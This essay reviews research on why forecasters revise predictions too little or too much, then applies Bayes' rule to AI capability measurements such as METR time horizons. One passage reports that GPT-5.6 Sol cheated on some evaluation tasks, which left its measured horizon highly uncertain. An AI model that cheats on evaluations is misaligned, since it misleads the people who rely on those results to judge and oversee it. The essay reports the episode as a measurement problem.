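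Bordalo and colleagues explain the overreaction with "diagnostic expectations", a theory based on Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's research into how people judge probability. In this theory, forecasters give too much weight to outcomes that the latest news has made more likely, even if those outcomes remain unlikely. Suppose a strong economic report raises the chance of a boom from 5% to 10%. Because the report brings booms to mind, a forecaster might act as if the chance were about 14%. That figure assumes the theory's one free parameter, θ, is 0.5, which is close to their estimate from the surveys. At that value, forecasters react to news about 50% more than they should.

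The average can still be slow when individuals overreact this much. In the normally distributed version of the inflation example, each member would move three quarters of the way to their reading instead of half. If inflation will be 4%, the average rises to 3.5%, which is still too low because no member has responded to anyone else's reading. The slope is 1/3 for the average and −1/3 for individuals. With stronger overreaction or less noisy readings, the average would overshoot too. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer argue in a later article that average beliefs sometimes overreact, becoming too optimistic in good times and too pessimistic in bad ones.

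### Evidence that individuals underreact

*Intrinsic Expectations Persistence* (Fuhrer, 2018) concludes instead that individuals underreact. It uses the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, the European Central Bank's equivalent, and the University of Michigan's survey of consumers, which re-interviews some households after six months. In the paper's main test, forecasters' revisions in all three surveys depended on how far their previous forecast had been from the panel's previous median. A US forecaster whose inflation forecast had been one point above the median tended to lower it by an extra 0.5 to 0.6 points in the next quarter. For households the figure was about 0.7. Fuhrer interprets this to mean that people tie new forecasts to their old ones and absorb the information in the median only gradually.

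However, forecasters who update perfectly can produce the same pattern. In the inflation example, if the average of 3% were published, everyone could infer that inflation will be 4%. Members at 4%, one point above the average, would stay there, while members at 2%, one point below it, would rise by two points. Fuhrer's regression would then give a coefficient of −1, even further from zero than the estimates from the surveys. A forecaster who overreacted to a private reading and then corrected the mistake would also move back towards the median.

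Fuhrer also found that only 6% to 7% of US forecasters left their forecast for the coming four quarters unchanged from one survey to the next. If averages were slow because people didn't update at all, the usual inflation estimate implies that more than half would have left theirs unchanged. Among the forecasters who did revise, information available when they answered explained 14% to 25% of the variation in their errors. Fuhrer therefore agrees with Bordalo and colleagues that individuals use information inefficiently, but disagrees about the direction.

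Fuhrer also argues that the error-on-revision test is a weak test of how individuals respond to news. Once the regression includes the level of the new forecast, the revision no longer helps predict the error. High forecasts tended to be too high whether or not the forecaster had just raised them.

### Why the studies disagree

Noise in the reported numbers can push the two tests towards opposite conclusions. The error-on-revision test treats noise as overreaction. But if a forecaster carelessly enters a number that is too high, their next forecast returns to normal, moving back towards the median, and Fuhrer's test counts that as underreaction. The noise need not be large. If genuine revisions have a variance of 1 and each answer contains noise with a variance of 0.2, an otherwise efficient forecaster will have an error-on-revision slope of −0.2/1.4, or −0.14. Several of the individual slopes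 that Bordalo and colleagues found are about this size.

Juodis and Kučinskas (2023), in *Quantifying noise in survey expectations*, estimate that noise makes up 10% to 30% of professional forecasters' mean squared error. Sung (2021), in *Macroeconomic Expectations and Cognitive Noise*, argues that random errors in processing new information and remembering old information could together explain both the slow averages and the excessive individual revisions. Bordalo and colleagues tried to rule out noise by comparing errors at one forecast horizon with revisions at another, so that a mistake in a single number could not affect both. The slopes remained negative, which makes typing errors a less likely explanation but is weaker evidence against careless days that shift all of a forecaster's answers together.

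Pooling forecasters can bias the result the other way. A habitual optimist tends to forecast too high and revise downwards as the facts come in, so their errors (outcome minus forecast) and revisions are both negative. Pooling optimists with pessimists, whose errors and revisions are both positive, produces a positive slope that looks like underreaction. For GDP price inflation, the pooled slope was 0.18, but the median slope was −0.11 when Bordalo and colleagues ran a separate regression for each forecaster.

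Whether individual forecasters overreact or underreact also depends on what they are forecasting, and when. Angeletos, Huo and Sastry (2020), in *Imperfect Macroeconomic Expectations*, found an individual slope for inflation of 0.14 between 1968 and 2017, but −0.26 from 1984 onwards. For unemployment, the slope was positive in both periods. Bordalo and colleagues found less overreaction for variables whose changes last longer. Wang (2021), in *Under- and Overreaction in Yield Curve Expectations*, found a similar pattern within interest rates, where forecasters underestimate the persistence of the more lasting component and overestimate the persistence of the more fleeting one. AI capabilities rarely decline once a system has reached them, so overreaction may be less common among AI forecasters than among economists in general.

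Forecasts can also react too little and then too much to the same event. Angeletos and colleagues tracked the average US forecast after two kinds of economic shock, one that drives most cyclical swings in unemployment and one that drives most of those in inflation. Forecasters underestimated the effects at first. The errors changed sign after about four quarters for unemployment and six for inflation, because forecasters were still predicting effects that had already faded. Angeletos and colleagues conclude that people learn about a shock slowly but then expect it to last longer than it does. A single error-on-revision slope averages over both phases, so it can indicate underreaction even if forecasters later overshoot. Coibion and Gorodnichenko's 2012 study of economic shocks could not have detected this reversal, because its method required the errors to keep the same sign.

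### Private hunches and public news

The most promising way to reconcile the individual studies is to separate the kinds of information forecasters respond to. Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, noticed that the US survey form prints the latest official figures beside the boxes for forecasters' answers. The forecasters had predicted those figures a quarter earlier, so the researchers could calculate how much each person should have been surprised. They then split each revision into a part due to this public news, a part due to the person's previous forecast, and a remainder that mostly reflects private information.

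Forecasters stuck too closely to their previous forecasts for every variable and horizon, as Fuhrer had argued. They also overreacted to private information in the great majority of cases and underreacted to public news in most. Kučinskas and Peters (2024), in *Measuring Under- and Overreaction in Expectation Formation*, used a different method on inflation forecasts and found that forecasters underreacted to shocks that affect everyone and overreacted to those specific to one forecaster.

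Adam and colleagues attribute all this to overconfidence in private information. They estimate that forecasters understate the standard deviation of the noise in that information by a factor of two to five. In the inflation example, even a factor of two would make a forecaster move 80% of the way to a private reading instead of 50%. The forecaster would then be too sure of the new forecast and give too little weight to the next public figure.

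Broer and Kohlhas also favour overconfidence as the explanation. They found that forecasters overreact to some public information and underreact to other public information, whereas the theory of diagnostic expectations predicts overreaction to all news. Bordalo and colleagues reply that overconfidence in private signals cannot make an average forecast overreact, yet the average forecast of federal government spending did. Neither theory fits every series, but the evidence for separating private from public information is fairly strong because several methods support it.

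### How sharing evidence changes the average

The more of their evidence forecasters share, the less of the average's slowness comes from averaging. Let *x* be the outcome minus the old forecast, with variance σ². As before, suppose that a forecaster's new information is worth as much in total as the old forecast. A share *p* of it now comes from a public signal with error *w*, whose variance is σ²/*p*, and the rest is private. The private errors cancel out, so for efficient forecasters

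average revision = ½(*x* + *pw*)

average error = ½(*x* − *pw*)

The slope is the covariance of these two divided by the variance of the revision:

slope = (σ² − *p*σ²) / (σ² + *p*σ²) = (1 − *p*) / (1 + *p*)

The slope is 1 when all the evidence is private, 1/3 when half of it is public, and zero when all of it is public. Bordalo and colleagues prove a similar result for their own model, in which making information more public lowers the slope for the average forecast but leaves the slope for individual forecasts unchanged. They suggest this is why average forecasts of long-term interest rates show little sign of slowness, since everyone can see market prices.

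An average with a lower slope can be less accurate. If everyone in the inflation example saw the same reading, the whole panel would be exactly right half the time and off by 2 points the other half, for a mean squared error of 2. With private readings, the average is always off by 1 point, for a mean squared error of 1. Panels become more accurate when members show each other evidence they already hold, because each member then knows more.

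### Evidence inside and outside AI companies

Much of the evidence about AI capabilities is public, including benchmark scores, METR's time horizons and the released models themselves. If all the members of an AI panel have absorbed the same results, averaging adds little slowness, and a slow median probably means slow members. But members may not have read the same results, and they learn different things from using AI in their own work. Anyone with a panel's individual answers can check this by calculating how often at least four fifths of the members revise in the same direction. Bordalo and colleagues found that in 74% of quarters, fewer than four fifths of the forecasters in the main US survey revised their GDP growth forecasts in the same direction, which suggests that they had noticed different news or interpreted it differently.

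AI companies also see results from their own models before anyone else does. A panel that knows nothing about an unpublished result has not underreacted to it. Clements (2022) points out in *Forecaster Efficiency, Accuracy and Disagreement* that forecasters can be efficient without having all the relevant information.

But a few well-informed members could make the average look slow. Suppose 5% of a panel have seen an unpublished result that warrants raising their forecasts by 20 points, and they do so. The mean rises by 1 point and the median hardly moves. When the result comes out, everyone else makes the same revision and the mean rises by another 19 points. The revision-on-revision test would indicate underreaction, even though every member responded immediately to what they knew.

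An average of probabilities can be far from the probability that the forecasters' combined evidence supports. Suppose five forecasters each start at 50% that a model will pass some test, and each finds a separate, independent clue that doubles the odds. Each correctly moves to 67%, so their average is also 67%. Together, the clues raise the odds to 32 to 1, or 97%. But if all five had found the same clue, 67% would be right. Correcting an average therefore requires knowing how much of the evidence its members share.

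If the average is slow because efficient members hold private evidence, the best remedy is to help them share it. A panel's organisers can print recent results on the questionnaire, circulate members' reasons, or ask again after showing the group's answers, as in the Delphi method. Telling everyone to revise more is riskier. In the inflation example, if members fully adopted their own readings, the average would be correct at 4%, but every individual forecast would be off by 2 points. If they all shared one misleading reading, the average would be off by 2 points too.

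If individual members update slowly, they need feedback on their own records. Clements corrected the forecasts of 50 US forecasters using only each person's earlier forecasts and outcomes. This considerably weakened the evidence that some were persistently more accurate than others, so many of their errors were regular enough to correct in advance. A panel on AI risk can make such corrections only if it keeps each member's answers and repeats its questions.

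## Why forecasters hold back

Researchers have offered at least six explanations for why forecasters revise slowly, and in one of them the forecasters make no mistake. The remedy depends on the cause. Feedback on past errors may help forecasters who misjudge evidence, but it doesn't help those who have already changed their minds without publishing a new forecast.

### Looking only now and then

Keeping a forecast current takes time, so forecasters may check the evidence only occasionally and leave their forecasts unchanged in between. This is the idea behind the sticky-information model. Under the model, forecasts should stay identical for long stretches, and the errors of people who have just revised should be unpredictable, because they use all the available evidence when they revise. If forecasters choose when to check, they should also update faster after an event that is hard to miss.

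Baker, McElroy and Sheng (2020) tested this last prediction using natural disasters, which economists cannot predict. They matched individual economic forecasts with disasters in 54 countries and found that information rigidity fell after large disasters. The quick revisions after the September 11 attacks fit the same pattern.

Inattention explains slow updating less well in ordinary quarters. Fuhrer found that few US professional forecasters leave their forecasts unchanged between surveys, and Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) add in *Learning About the Long Run* that these forecasters read the news every day and can easily see the official data. Inattention is a more natural explanation for slow updating by households, or by experts who forecast as a sideline.

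### Changing one's mind without changing the number

A published forecast can also lag behind what the forecaster believes. Revising it may mean rerunning a model, writing an explanation or looking inconsistent to clients. In *Lumpy Forecasts*, Baley and Turén (2024) studied about 100 forecasters a year who gave the financial data company Bloomberg their predictions of US inflation for the calendar year. Bloomberg shows each forecast until its author changes it. Between 2010 and 2019, only 43% of forecasts changed in a typical month, although a new official inflation figure came out every month. Those that changed moved by a quarter of a percentage point on average.

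These forecasters were more likely to revise when their old number was far from the current consensus or from a simple statistical projection. The size of that gap would not have mattered if chance alone had decided who saw the news, so missing the news is probably not the only reason they held back.

Baley and Turén explain the pattern with a model in which forecasters have rational beliefs but pay a fixed cost for each revision. With their estimates filled in, a forecaster's loss each month is

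(forecast − outcome)² + 0.263 × (forecast − consensus)² + 0.083 if the forecast has changed

If one month remains, the old forecast is 2.2%, and both the forecaster's belief and the consensus are now 2.4%, leaving the forecast alone adds 1.263 × 0.2² = 0.051 to the expected loss. This is less than the 0.083 penalty for changing it, so the forecaster keeps publishing 2.2% while believing 2.4%, and would revise only if the gap exceeded about 0.26 points. An outdated number adds more to the expected loss earlier in the year because it will count for more months. Bloomberg's forecasters did revise less often as the year went on.

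Without a penalty for revising, nearly everyone in the model revises every month, far more often than the forecasters did. With the penalty, the model also reproduces forecasters' apparent overreaction to their own information and underreaction to the consensus, which economists usually read as signs of irrationality. Efficiency tests on published forecasts may therefore reflect publishing habits as well as beliefs.

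When revising a forecast is burdensome, forecasters leave it unchanged for a while and then change it sharply, but the burden doesn't make one person's successive revisions go in the same direction. The correlation between successive revisions was −0.04 in the Bloomberg data and −0.16 in the model. The average of many such forecasts can still lag, because at any moment some forecasters have not yet updated.

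### Reputation

Forecasters also care about how their forecasts look beside other people's. In a 2006 article, Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen showed that this concern can move forecasts toward the consensus or away from it. Forecasters who want to protect a reputation may stay close to the crowd. In a contest with a single winner, entrants exaggerate whatever sets them apart, because they gain little from being right along with everyone else.

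Suppose public reports point to inflation of 3%, a forecaster's own analysis points to 5%, and the two are equally reliable. The honest forecast is 4%. A forecaster who wants to stay close to other forecasters might say 3.5%, giving public news too much weight, and one who wants to stand out might say 4.5%, giving it too little.

Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, found that participants in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters behaved like people trying to stand out. They gave too little weight to the previous consensus and to new official figures, and too much to the rest of their information. They neglected the consensus even more than the official figures, as they would if they wanted to differ from each other. The best evidence for this motive comes from a comparison with the Greenbook, forecasts that the Federal Reserve's staff prepare for internal use and release only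 about five years later. The staff have little reason to compete for attention, and their forecasts of the same variables showed no underreaction or overreaction.

This comparison is suggestive, but the Federal Reserve's staff may be better at using information. The US survey is also anonymous, which should weaken concern for reputation. Gemmi and Valchev reply that respondents send the survey the same numbers they publish elsewhere under their own names. Overconfidence in private information, the explanation Adam and colleagues favour, would produce much the same pattern in the survey even if forecasters were not acting strategically.

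Researchers also disagree about whether forecasters have an incentive to stay near the consensus or to move away from it. In Baley and Turén's model, the positive weight on the consensus means that Bloomberg's forecasters prefer to stay near it. But the model also produces underreaction to the consensus, so we can't infer from underreaction alone which incentive forecasters have.

The effect on a panel's average depends heavily on whether members want to stand out or stay near the consensus. If they exaggerate their private information to stand out, their individual mistakes mostly cancel out and the average forecast moves further than their average belief. Gemmi and Valchev estimate that the information rigidity (slowness to update) of forecasters' true beliefs is 30% higher than earlier estimates from published forecasts. Trying to stand out would therefore hide some of a panel's slowness,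 while trying to stay near the consensus would add to it.

### Misjudging how strong the evidence is

Other forecasters may look at the evidence and report honestly but still update too little because they misjudge how strong the evidence is. Psychologists call this conservatism. Lawrence Phillips and Ward Edwards studied it in 1966 with an experiment that researchers have since repeated in many forms. The experimenter secretly picks one of two containers, one holding mostly red chips and the other mostly blue, and draws chips from it. After each draw, subjects state the probability that it is the mostly red one. They know the contents of both containers, so their answers can be compared with the exact probability given by Bayes' rule. Their estimates usually move in the right direction but not far enough.

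Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler argue in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2024) that this finding depends on the strength of the evidence experimenters chose. In earlier experiments of this type with a single draw, the more likely colour always had at least a 60% chance of appearing. Augenblick and colleagues gave 500 people a version with two decks of cards that included much weaker evidence. According to the curve they fitted to the answers, someone who should move from 50% to 95% stops at about 88%, but someone who should move from 50% to 51% goes to about 52%, as if the evidence were twice as strong as it was.

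One explanation is that people can usually tell which way evidence points but are unsure how strong it is, so they treat most evidence as moderately strong. This tendency was greater among people with less practice at the task and among those who said they were less certain of their answers. If people are also unsure which way the evidence points, the same theory generally predicts that they will respond too little to it.

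The pattern also appears outside card games. In another experiment, 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning before and after a basket. They reacted too much in the first quarter, when one basket hardly matters, and too little in the fourth. Augenblick and colleagues then examined betting on about 260,000 sporting events and some 20 years of prices for options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They tested whether the probabilities implied by these markets moved, on average, as much as uncertainty fell, as an efficient forecaster's must. The probabilities generally moved too much when the outcome was far off. In the last two weeks before options expired, those implied by option prices moved by the right amount or too little.

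If this explanation is right, a forecaster will overreact to routine news and underreact to important news. Their average response to all news could then look about right, even if they respond far too little to the few results that matter most.

Whether people underreact to new information also depends on what they are asked. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, gave participants the same information and found that they underreacted when judging the hidden state behind it but overreacted when predicting the next outcome. Bastianello and Imas (2025), in *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*, similarly report that underreaction is more common in experiments on judging a hidden state, while overreaction is more common in surveys of economic forecasts. Researchers should therefore be careful about applying results from urn experiments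 to numerical forecasts.

### Overlooking how often the world changes

In the usual urn experiment, the experimenter never swaps the urn. Real forecasters must also ask whether a surprising result means that the process itself has changed. *Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005) tested this with 40 people at the University of Chicago. A computer began by drawing balls from a mostly red urn. Before each draw, it might switch permanently to a mostly blue one, with a known probability between 2% and 20%. The colour split also varied from 60–40 to 90–10, and a more lopsided split made each ball stronger evidence of which urn was in use. After each ball, subjects estimated the probability that the switch had happened.

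Massey and Wu expected people to focus on the balls and pay too little attention to the system producing them, a bias they call system neglect. People would then distinguish too little between stable and unstable settings, and between clear and noisy evidence. They would therefore underreact most when change is frequent and evidence is clear.

In the unstable setting, a blue ball warranted a median rise of 23.1 percentage points, and subjects raised their answers by 11.6. When switches were rarest and balls least informative, the warranted rise was 5.6 points, and subjects raised their answers by 2.2. Subjects fell short by many more points in the unstable setting, as Massey and Wu predicted, but they made a slightly larger share of the warranted revision there (50%, compared with 39%).

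A model Massey and Wu fitted to the subjects' answers supports system neglect more clearly. Subjects behaved as if a 20% chance of switching were 10% and a 2% chance were about 3.4%. They treated a ball that was nine times as likely under the new urn as if it were about 5.5 times as likely, and a ball that was 1.5 times as likely as if it were about twice as likely. If the first ball is blue in the most unstable and most informative setting, the correct probability of a switch is 69%, but the fitted model gives 38%.

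Subjects learned the true answer after every round of ten balls. Their neglect was worst in the first few rounds but persisted through all 18. A more recent experiment, *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, found the same pattern. People in both experiments used the probability of change badly even though they knew it, and outside the laboratory they also have to estimate it.

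### Learning slowly without making a mistake

In all the explanations so far, forecasters ignore, withhold or misread information. Farmer and colleagues show that they can make the same predictable errors without doing any of these. Forecasters have to learn how the economy works from the same data they are trying to forecast, but tests of forecast efficiency usually assume that they already know how it works and lack only the latest news.

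Farmer and colleagues illustrate this with the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills. They treat the rate as the sum of a lasting part, which stays wherever each shock leaves it, and a temporary part, which drifts back to normal. When the rate rises, a forecaster has to judge how much of the rise will last. A forecaster who starts out believing that most changes fade will predict a return to normal. If the changes persist, those predictions will repeatedly be wrong in the same direction, and each revision will tend to be too small.

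A rational forecaster will eventually correct this belief, but this can take a very long time. Lasting changes and slow-fading ones look much the same from one quarter to the next, so forecasters learn little about the long run from each new figure. Farmer and colleagues simulated 500 histories of 275 quarters each, with forecasters who applied Bayes' rule perfectly. The table compares the simulated forecasters' error-on-revision slopes with those of the actual average forecasts from 1981 to 2019.

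| | One quarter ahead | Two quarters | Three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners who at first expect changes to fade too soon | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Learners whose initial beliefs are centred on the truth | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Learners who at first expect changes to last too long | −0.52 | −0.55 | −0.53 |
| Actual US forecasters | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.62 |

The learners who expected changes to fade sooner than they did closely resembled the real forecasters, and after almost 70 years their beliefs were still well short of the truth. They were already learning as much from their past errors as the evidence allowed, so only someone who knew the true process could recognize the pattern as a mistake.

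A weakness of this explanation is that it is hard to refute unless we know what real forecasters believed at the start. Different initial beliefs can produce underreaction, overreaction or neither, and Farmer and colleagues searched for the ones that would best reproduce the known errors. They defend these beliefs as reasonable for 1951, when their learners start, because interest rates had been stable for centuries. The yield on long-term British government bonds never rose above 6% from 1727 to 1951.

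The learning model explains why average forecasts update slowly, but not why individuals overreact to news about many variables. Farmer and colleagues accept that it would need an additional bias to explain that. Forecasters learn quickly when a pattern repeats often or when shocks fade quickly, so learning is a poor explanation for slow forecast revisions in such series. In the peso problem that Hajdini and Kurmann describe, forecasters also make no mistake, but they already know how the regimes work, and the sample happens to contain too few regime changes.

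### Which explanations fit AI forecasters

These studies examined economists, market traders, sports bettors and volunteers, none of whom were forecasting AI. All six explanations are therefore inferences from other fields when applied to AI forecasters, and a few observations support or count against them.

Inattention is a plausible reason for slow updates among AI experts who forecast only when a survey arrives. But the schedule of a panel such as LEAP would produce the same delay even if every member followed AI closely.

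In Cotra's time-horizon forecast, we can directly observe a published AI forecast lagging behind what the forecaster believed. Anyone who read only the January figures would have mistaken a publishing delay for a slow change of mind. The problem is probably common wherever a revision requires a new model run and a long explanation, as it does for the AI Futures Project. It should be smaller on panels that ask every member for a new forecast.

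AI forecasters who fear being accused of hype have a reason to stay near the consensus, but those competing for attention or a tournament's top prize have a reason to exaggerate. We can only guess which incentive is stronger without comparing what the same people say in public and in private.

The findings on weak and strong evidence suggest that AI forecasters may react too much to routine model releases and too little to rare surprises. They may also react too little when a result is ambiguous, for example when a high benchmark score might mean only that the model saw the questions in training. Forecasters may also err differently when judging the current state of the world than when predicting outcomes, so the same person could be slow to accept that AI progress has sped up and still expect too much from the next model.

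System neglect does not clearly predict that people will underreact to evidence about AI. New training methods can change the pace of progress, and people who overlook this will underreact. But measurements of AI capabilities, such as METR's time horizons, are often very noisy, and overlooking the noise leads to overreaction, which could partly offset the first mistake.

Slow learning about the trend is the explanation that best fits AI forecasters' circumstances. They have only a few years of data, and the central question is whether recent fast progress will last. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that a speed-up is permanent, and each quarter brings a noisy result that is 1.5 times as likely if the speed-up is permanent as if it is temporary. Bayes' rule raises the probability to 27%, 36%, 46% and then 56%. Each update is correct, but a critic looking back after a year would see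 four upward revisions in a row and might conclude that the forecaster had updated too slowly.

Some small revisions are still underreactions. Suppose the same forecaster had given a particular result a 40% chance if the speed-up was permanent and a 4% chance otherwise. If the result occurs, the forecaster's odds that the speed-up is permanent should rise tenfold, taking the probability from 20% to 71%. A forecaster who moves only to 30% has underreacted by their own stated beliefs, however hard it is to learn about long-run trends.

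## How far one capability result should move a forecast

Before we can call a forecaster slow, we need to know how far they should have moved. Economists have tests that get around this, but the tests need long series of forecasts, which few AI forecasters have. The alternative is to calculate how far each result should have moved the forecast, based on what the forecaster believed beforehand and how well the result distinguishes between the possibilities.

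### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 50% gives odds of 1 (even odds), 75% gives 3 and 90% gives 9. In this form, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio of 3 triples the odds of the hypothesis, while a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, even if the result looks impressive.

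The same evidence moves forecasters by different amounts when they start from different probabilities. A likelihood ratio of 3 takes one forecaster from 50% to 75%, another from 10% to 25%, and a third from 1% to about 3%. All three have updated fully, so we can't tell who is slow by comparing percentage points. Bayes' rule also takes the old odds as given, so we can use it to show that someone responded too little, but not that their starting forecast was wrong.

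### Two trends for time horizons

Forecasters of AI time horizons have faced roughly this choice between two hypotheses. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months. Growth then seemed to speed up. In the LessWrong post *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

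Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to a slow trend, doubling every seven months, and a fast one, doubling every four. After eight months, the slow trend predicts 8/7 = 1.14 doublings and the fast trend predicts 2. The forecaster observes 1.9 doublings, with a standard error of 0.5. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the likelihood of the observation under each trend is proportional to

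exp[−(observed − predicted)² / (2 × 0.5²)]

The likelihood of the result is 0.32 under the slow trend and 0.98 under the fast one. The likelihood ratio is about 3, which raises the probability of the fast trend from 50% to about 75%. A second, independent result like the first multiplies the odds by 3 again, raising the probability to about 90%.

If the two trends are equally likely, the right forecast for the following year is midway between them, at 2.36 doublings, or growth of about five times. It should rise to 2.69 doublings after the first result and to 2.88 after the second, or growth of more than seven times. A forecaster who still says 2.36 after both results is about half a doubling too low by their own assumptions.

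The time between measurements matters a lot because the two trends take time to separate. The table shows how the same forecaster should respond to a single result exactly on the fast trend.

| Months elapsed | Slow trend predicts | Fast trend predicts | Likelihood ratio | Probability of fast trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.57 doublings | 1 doubling | 1.4 | 59% |
| 8 | 1.14 doublings | 2 doublings | 4.3 | 81% |
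| 12 | 1.71 doublings | 3 doublings | 27 | 96% |

A forecaster is right to barely update after four months of fast progress, but not after a year of it. Experiments suggest that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, so calculating the likelihood ratio is safer than guessing it.

Two hypotheses are too few for real use. If the forecaster observed three doublings in eight months, the calculation would favour the fast trend by more than 100 to 1, even though the result is two standard errors above what that trend predicts. Such a result would suggest that growth may be faster than either trend, so a forecaster should always keep some probability for rates they have not named.

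### How noisy the measurements are

The size of the update depends heavily on the standard error. In early 2026, Cotra reported a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for a new model. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, which implies a standard error of about 0.9 doublings. With a standard error that large, the result in the example would raise the probability of the fast trend only from 50% to 58%.

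The interval is wide because METR has few tasks long enough to test the best models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. Running the same tasks repeatedly helps less than one might expect. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that a model's attempts at a task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

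Some errors cancel out when we compare models with each other. For 29% of its tasks, METR had to rely on an expert's estimate of how long people take. If such times are wrong, every model's time horizon shifts in the same direction. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the human times could plausibly change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend could still be distorted if METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, because it would then have underestimated the length of those tasks in particular.

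METR's figures are therefore better evidence about how fast AI is improving than about exactly how long a task it can do. They are poor evidence about small differences between models. A 20% gain is only about a quarter of a doubling, and METR (2026), in a note on the measure's limitations, advises against caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

### When a good score is weak evidence

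A score can be high for reasons unrelated to the pace of progress, such as contamination, where a model has seen the test questions or answers in training. Suppose there is a 30% chance that contamination would have produced the 1.9 doublings whichever trend is true. The likelihood under the slow trend rises from 0.32 to 0.7 × 0.32 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.52, so the likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 1.9. The probability of the fast trend then rises to 65% instead of 75%.

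Cheating during the test has the same effect. In June 2026, METR could not settle on a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert, the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left out those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. The highest estimate is more than four doublings above the lowest, a wider gap than the two trends would produce in two years.

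Several good results may also count for little more than one if their errors are correlated. Two equally precise results whose errors have a correlation of *r* count as 2/(1 + *r*) independent results. With a correlation of 0.5, the two results in the earlier example would raise the probability of the fast trend to 82%, not 90%. AI tests can be closely related. In *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, Donahue (2026) found that a general score based on other benchmarks accounted for about 98% of the variation in METR's time horizons across 14 recent models. Donahue used it to predict a time horizon of about 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos a month before METR published its own measurement. Anyone who had already raised their forecast because of Mythos's other scores should have responded only to the difference between METR's result and that prediction.

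A test result is weaker evidence when the decision to publish it depends on what it shows. Suppose a company announces that one of its tests showed at least 1.9 doublings in eight months. If it ran only one test, the chance of such a result is 58% under the fast trend and 6.5% under the slow one, a ratio of about 9. If it ran five independent tests and announced the best, the chances rise to 99% and 29%, and the ratio drops to 3.5.

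Outsiders often can't tell how much has been held back. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is unusually clear about this. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The redactions don't necessarily bias the conclusions, but readers have to rely on METR's judgement, and METR states that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

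Researchers also revise their measurements. METR introduced a larger set of tasks in January 2026. In March it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its figures, according to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In another note that month, METR (2026) estimated that better modelling would perhaps raise time horizons at 80% success by about 20%, and could not rule out an increase of 50%. The difference between an old figure and a new one can therefore reflect changes in method as well as progress in AI. Forecasters may still have good reason to respond to a change in method. The AI Futures Project shortened its estimate of the doubling time in April partly because the trend was faster on METR's new tasks.

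### From the benchmark to the milestone

Most people care about time horizons because they might help predict something else, such as when AI will automate research. The two can be only weakly related. Suppose a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 if the fast trend is right and a 40% chance if the slow one is. When the probability of the fast trend rises from 50% to 75%, the probability of the milestone rises only from 50% to 55%. A critic who expected it to rise by 25 points would be wrong to call this 5-point revision slow.

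There are good reasons to think measured capability is only loosely linked to performance on real work. Lifland and colleagues write that it is unclear what time horizon would correspond to automated coding, or whether any finite one would. METR's tasks mostly come from software engineering, and a computer can check the answers. METR found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer visually. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of them useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard the group expects of its employees.

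Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. Naam compared time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons for the same models were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. The comparison is rough because the benchmark-based horizons were converted from Epoch AI's index rather than measured directly, and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. Even so, a gap this large is a strong reason to revise forecasts about real work by less than forecasts about benchmarks.

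Time horizons for real work could be 33 times shorter than those on benchmarks and still double just as quickly. They would then reach any given length about five doublings later, a delay of 20 months at four months per doubling. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly than benchmark trends between June and October. If that continues, the delay will keep getting longer.

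### Equal gains on a scale that runs out

The significance of a ten-point gain on a test scored from 0% to 100% can depend heavily on the starting score. Going from 50% to 60% removes a fifth of the errors, while going from 89% to 99% removes ten elevenths of them. Scores near 100% also leave little room to measure further progress.

Suppose that over the next year slow progress would triple a model's odds of answering each question correctly, and fast progress would multiply them by nine. If the model now scores 50%, slow progress takes it to 75% and fast progress to 90%. On a test of 100 independent questions, a score of 90 would multiply the odds of fast rather than slow progress by about 1,400. If the model now scores 95%, slow progress takes it to 98.3% and fast progress to 99.4%. A score of 99 would leave the odds of fast progress almost unchanged, and even a perfect score would multiply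 them only by about 3. Real test questions are related to each other, so the figure of 1,400 would be much smaller in practice, but the test would still provide stronger evidence when the model starts at 50% than when it starts at 95%.

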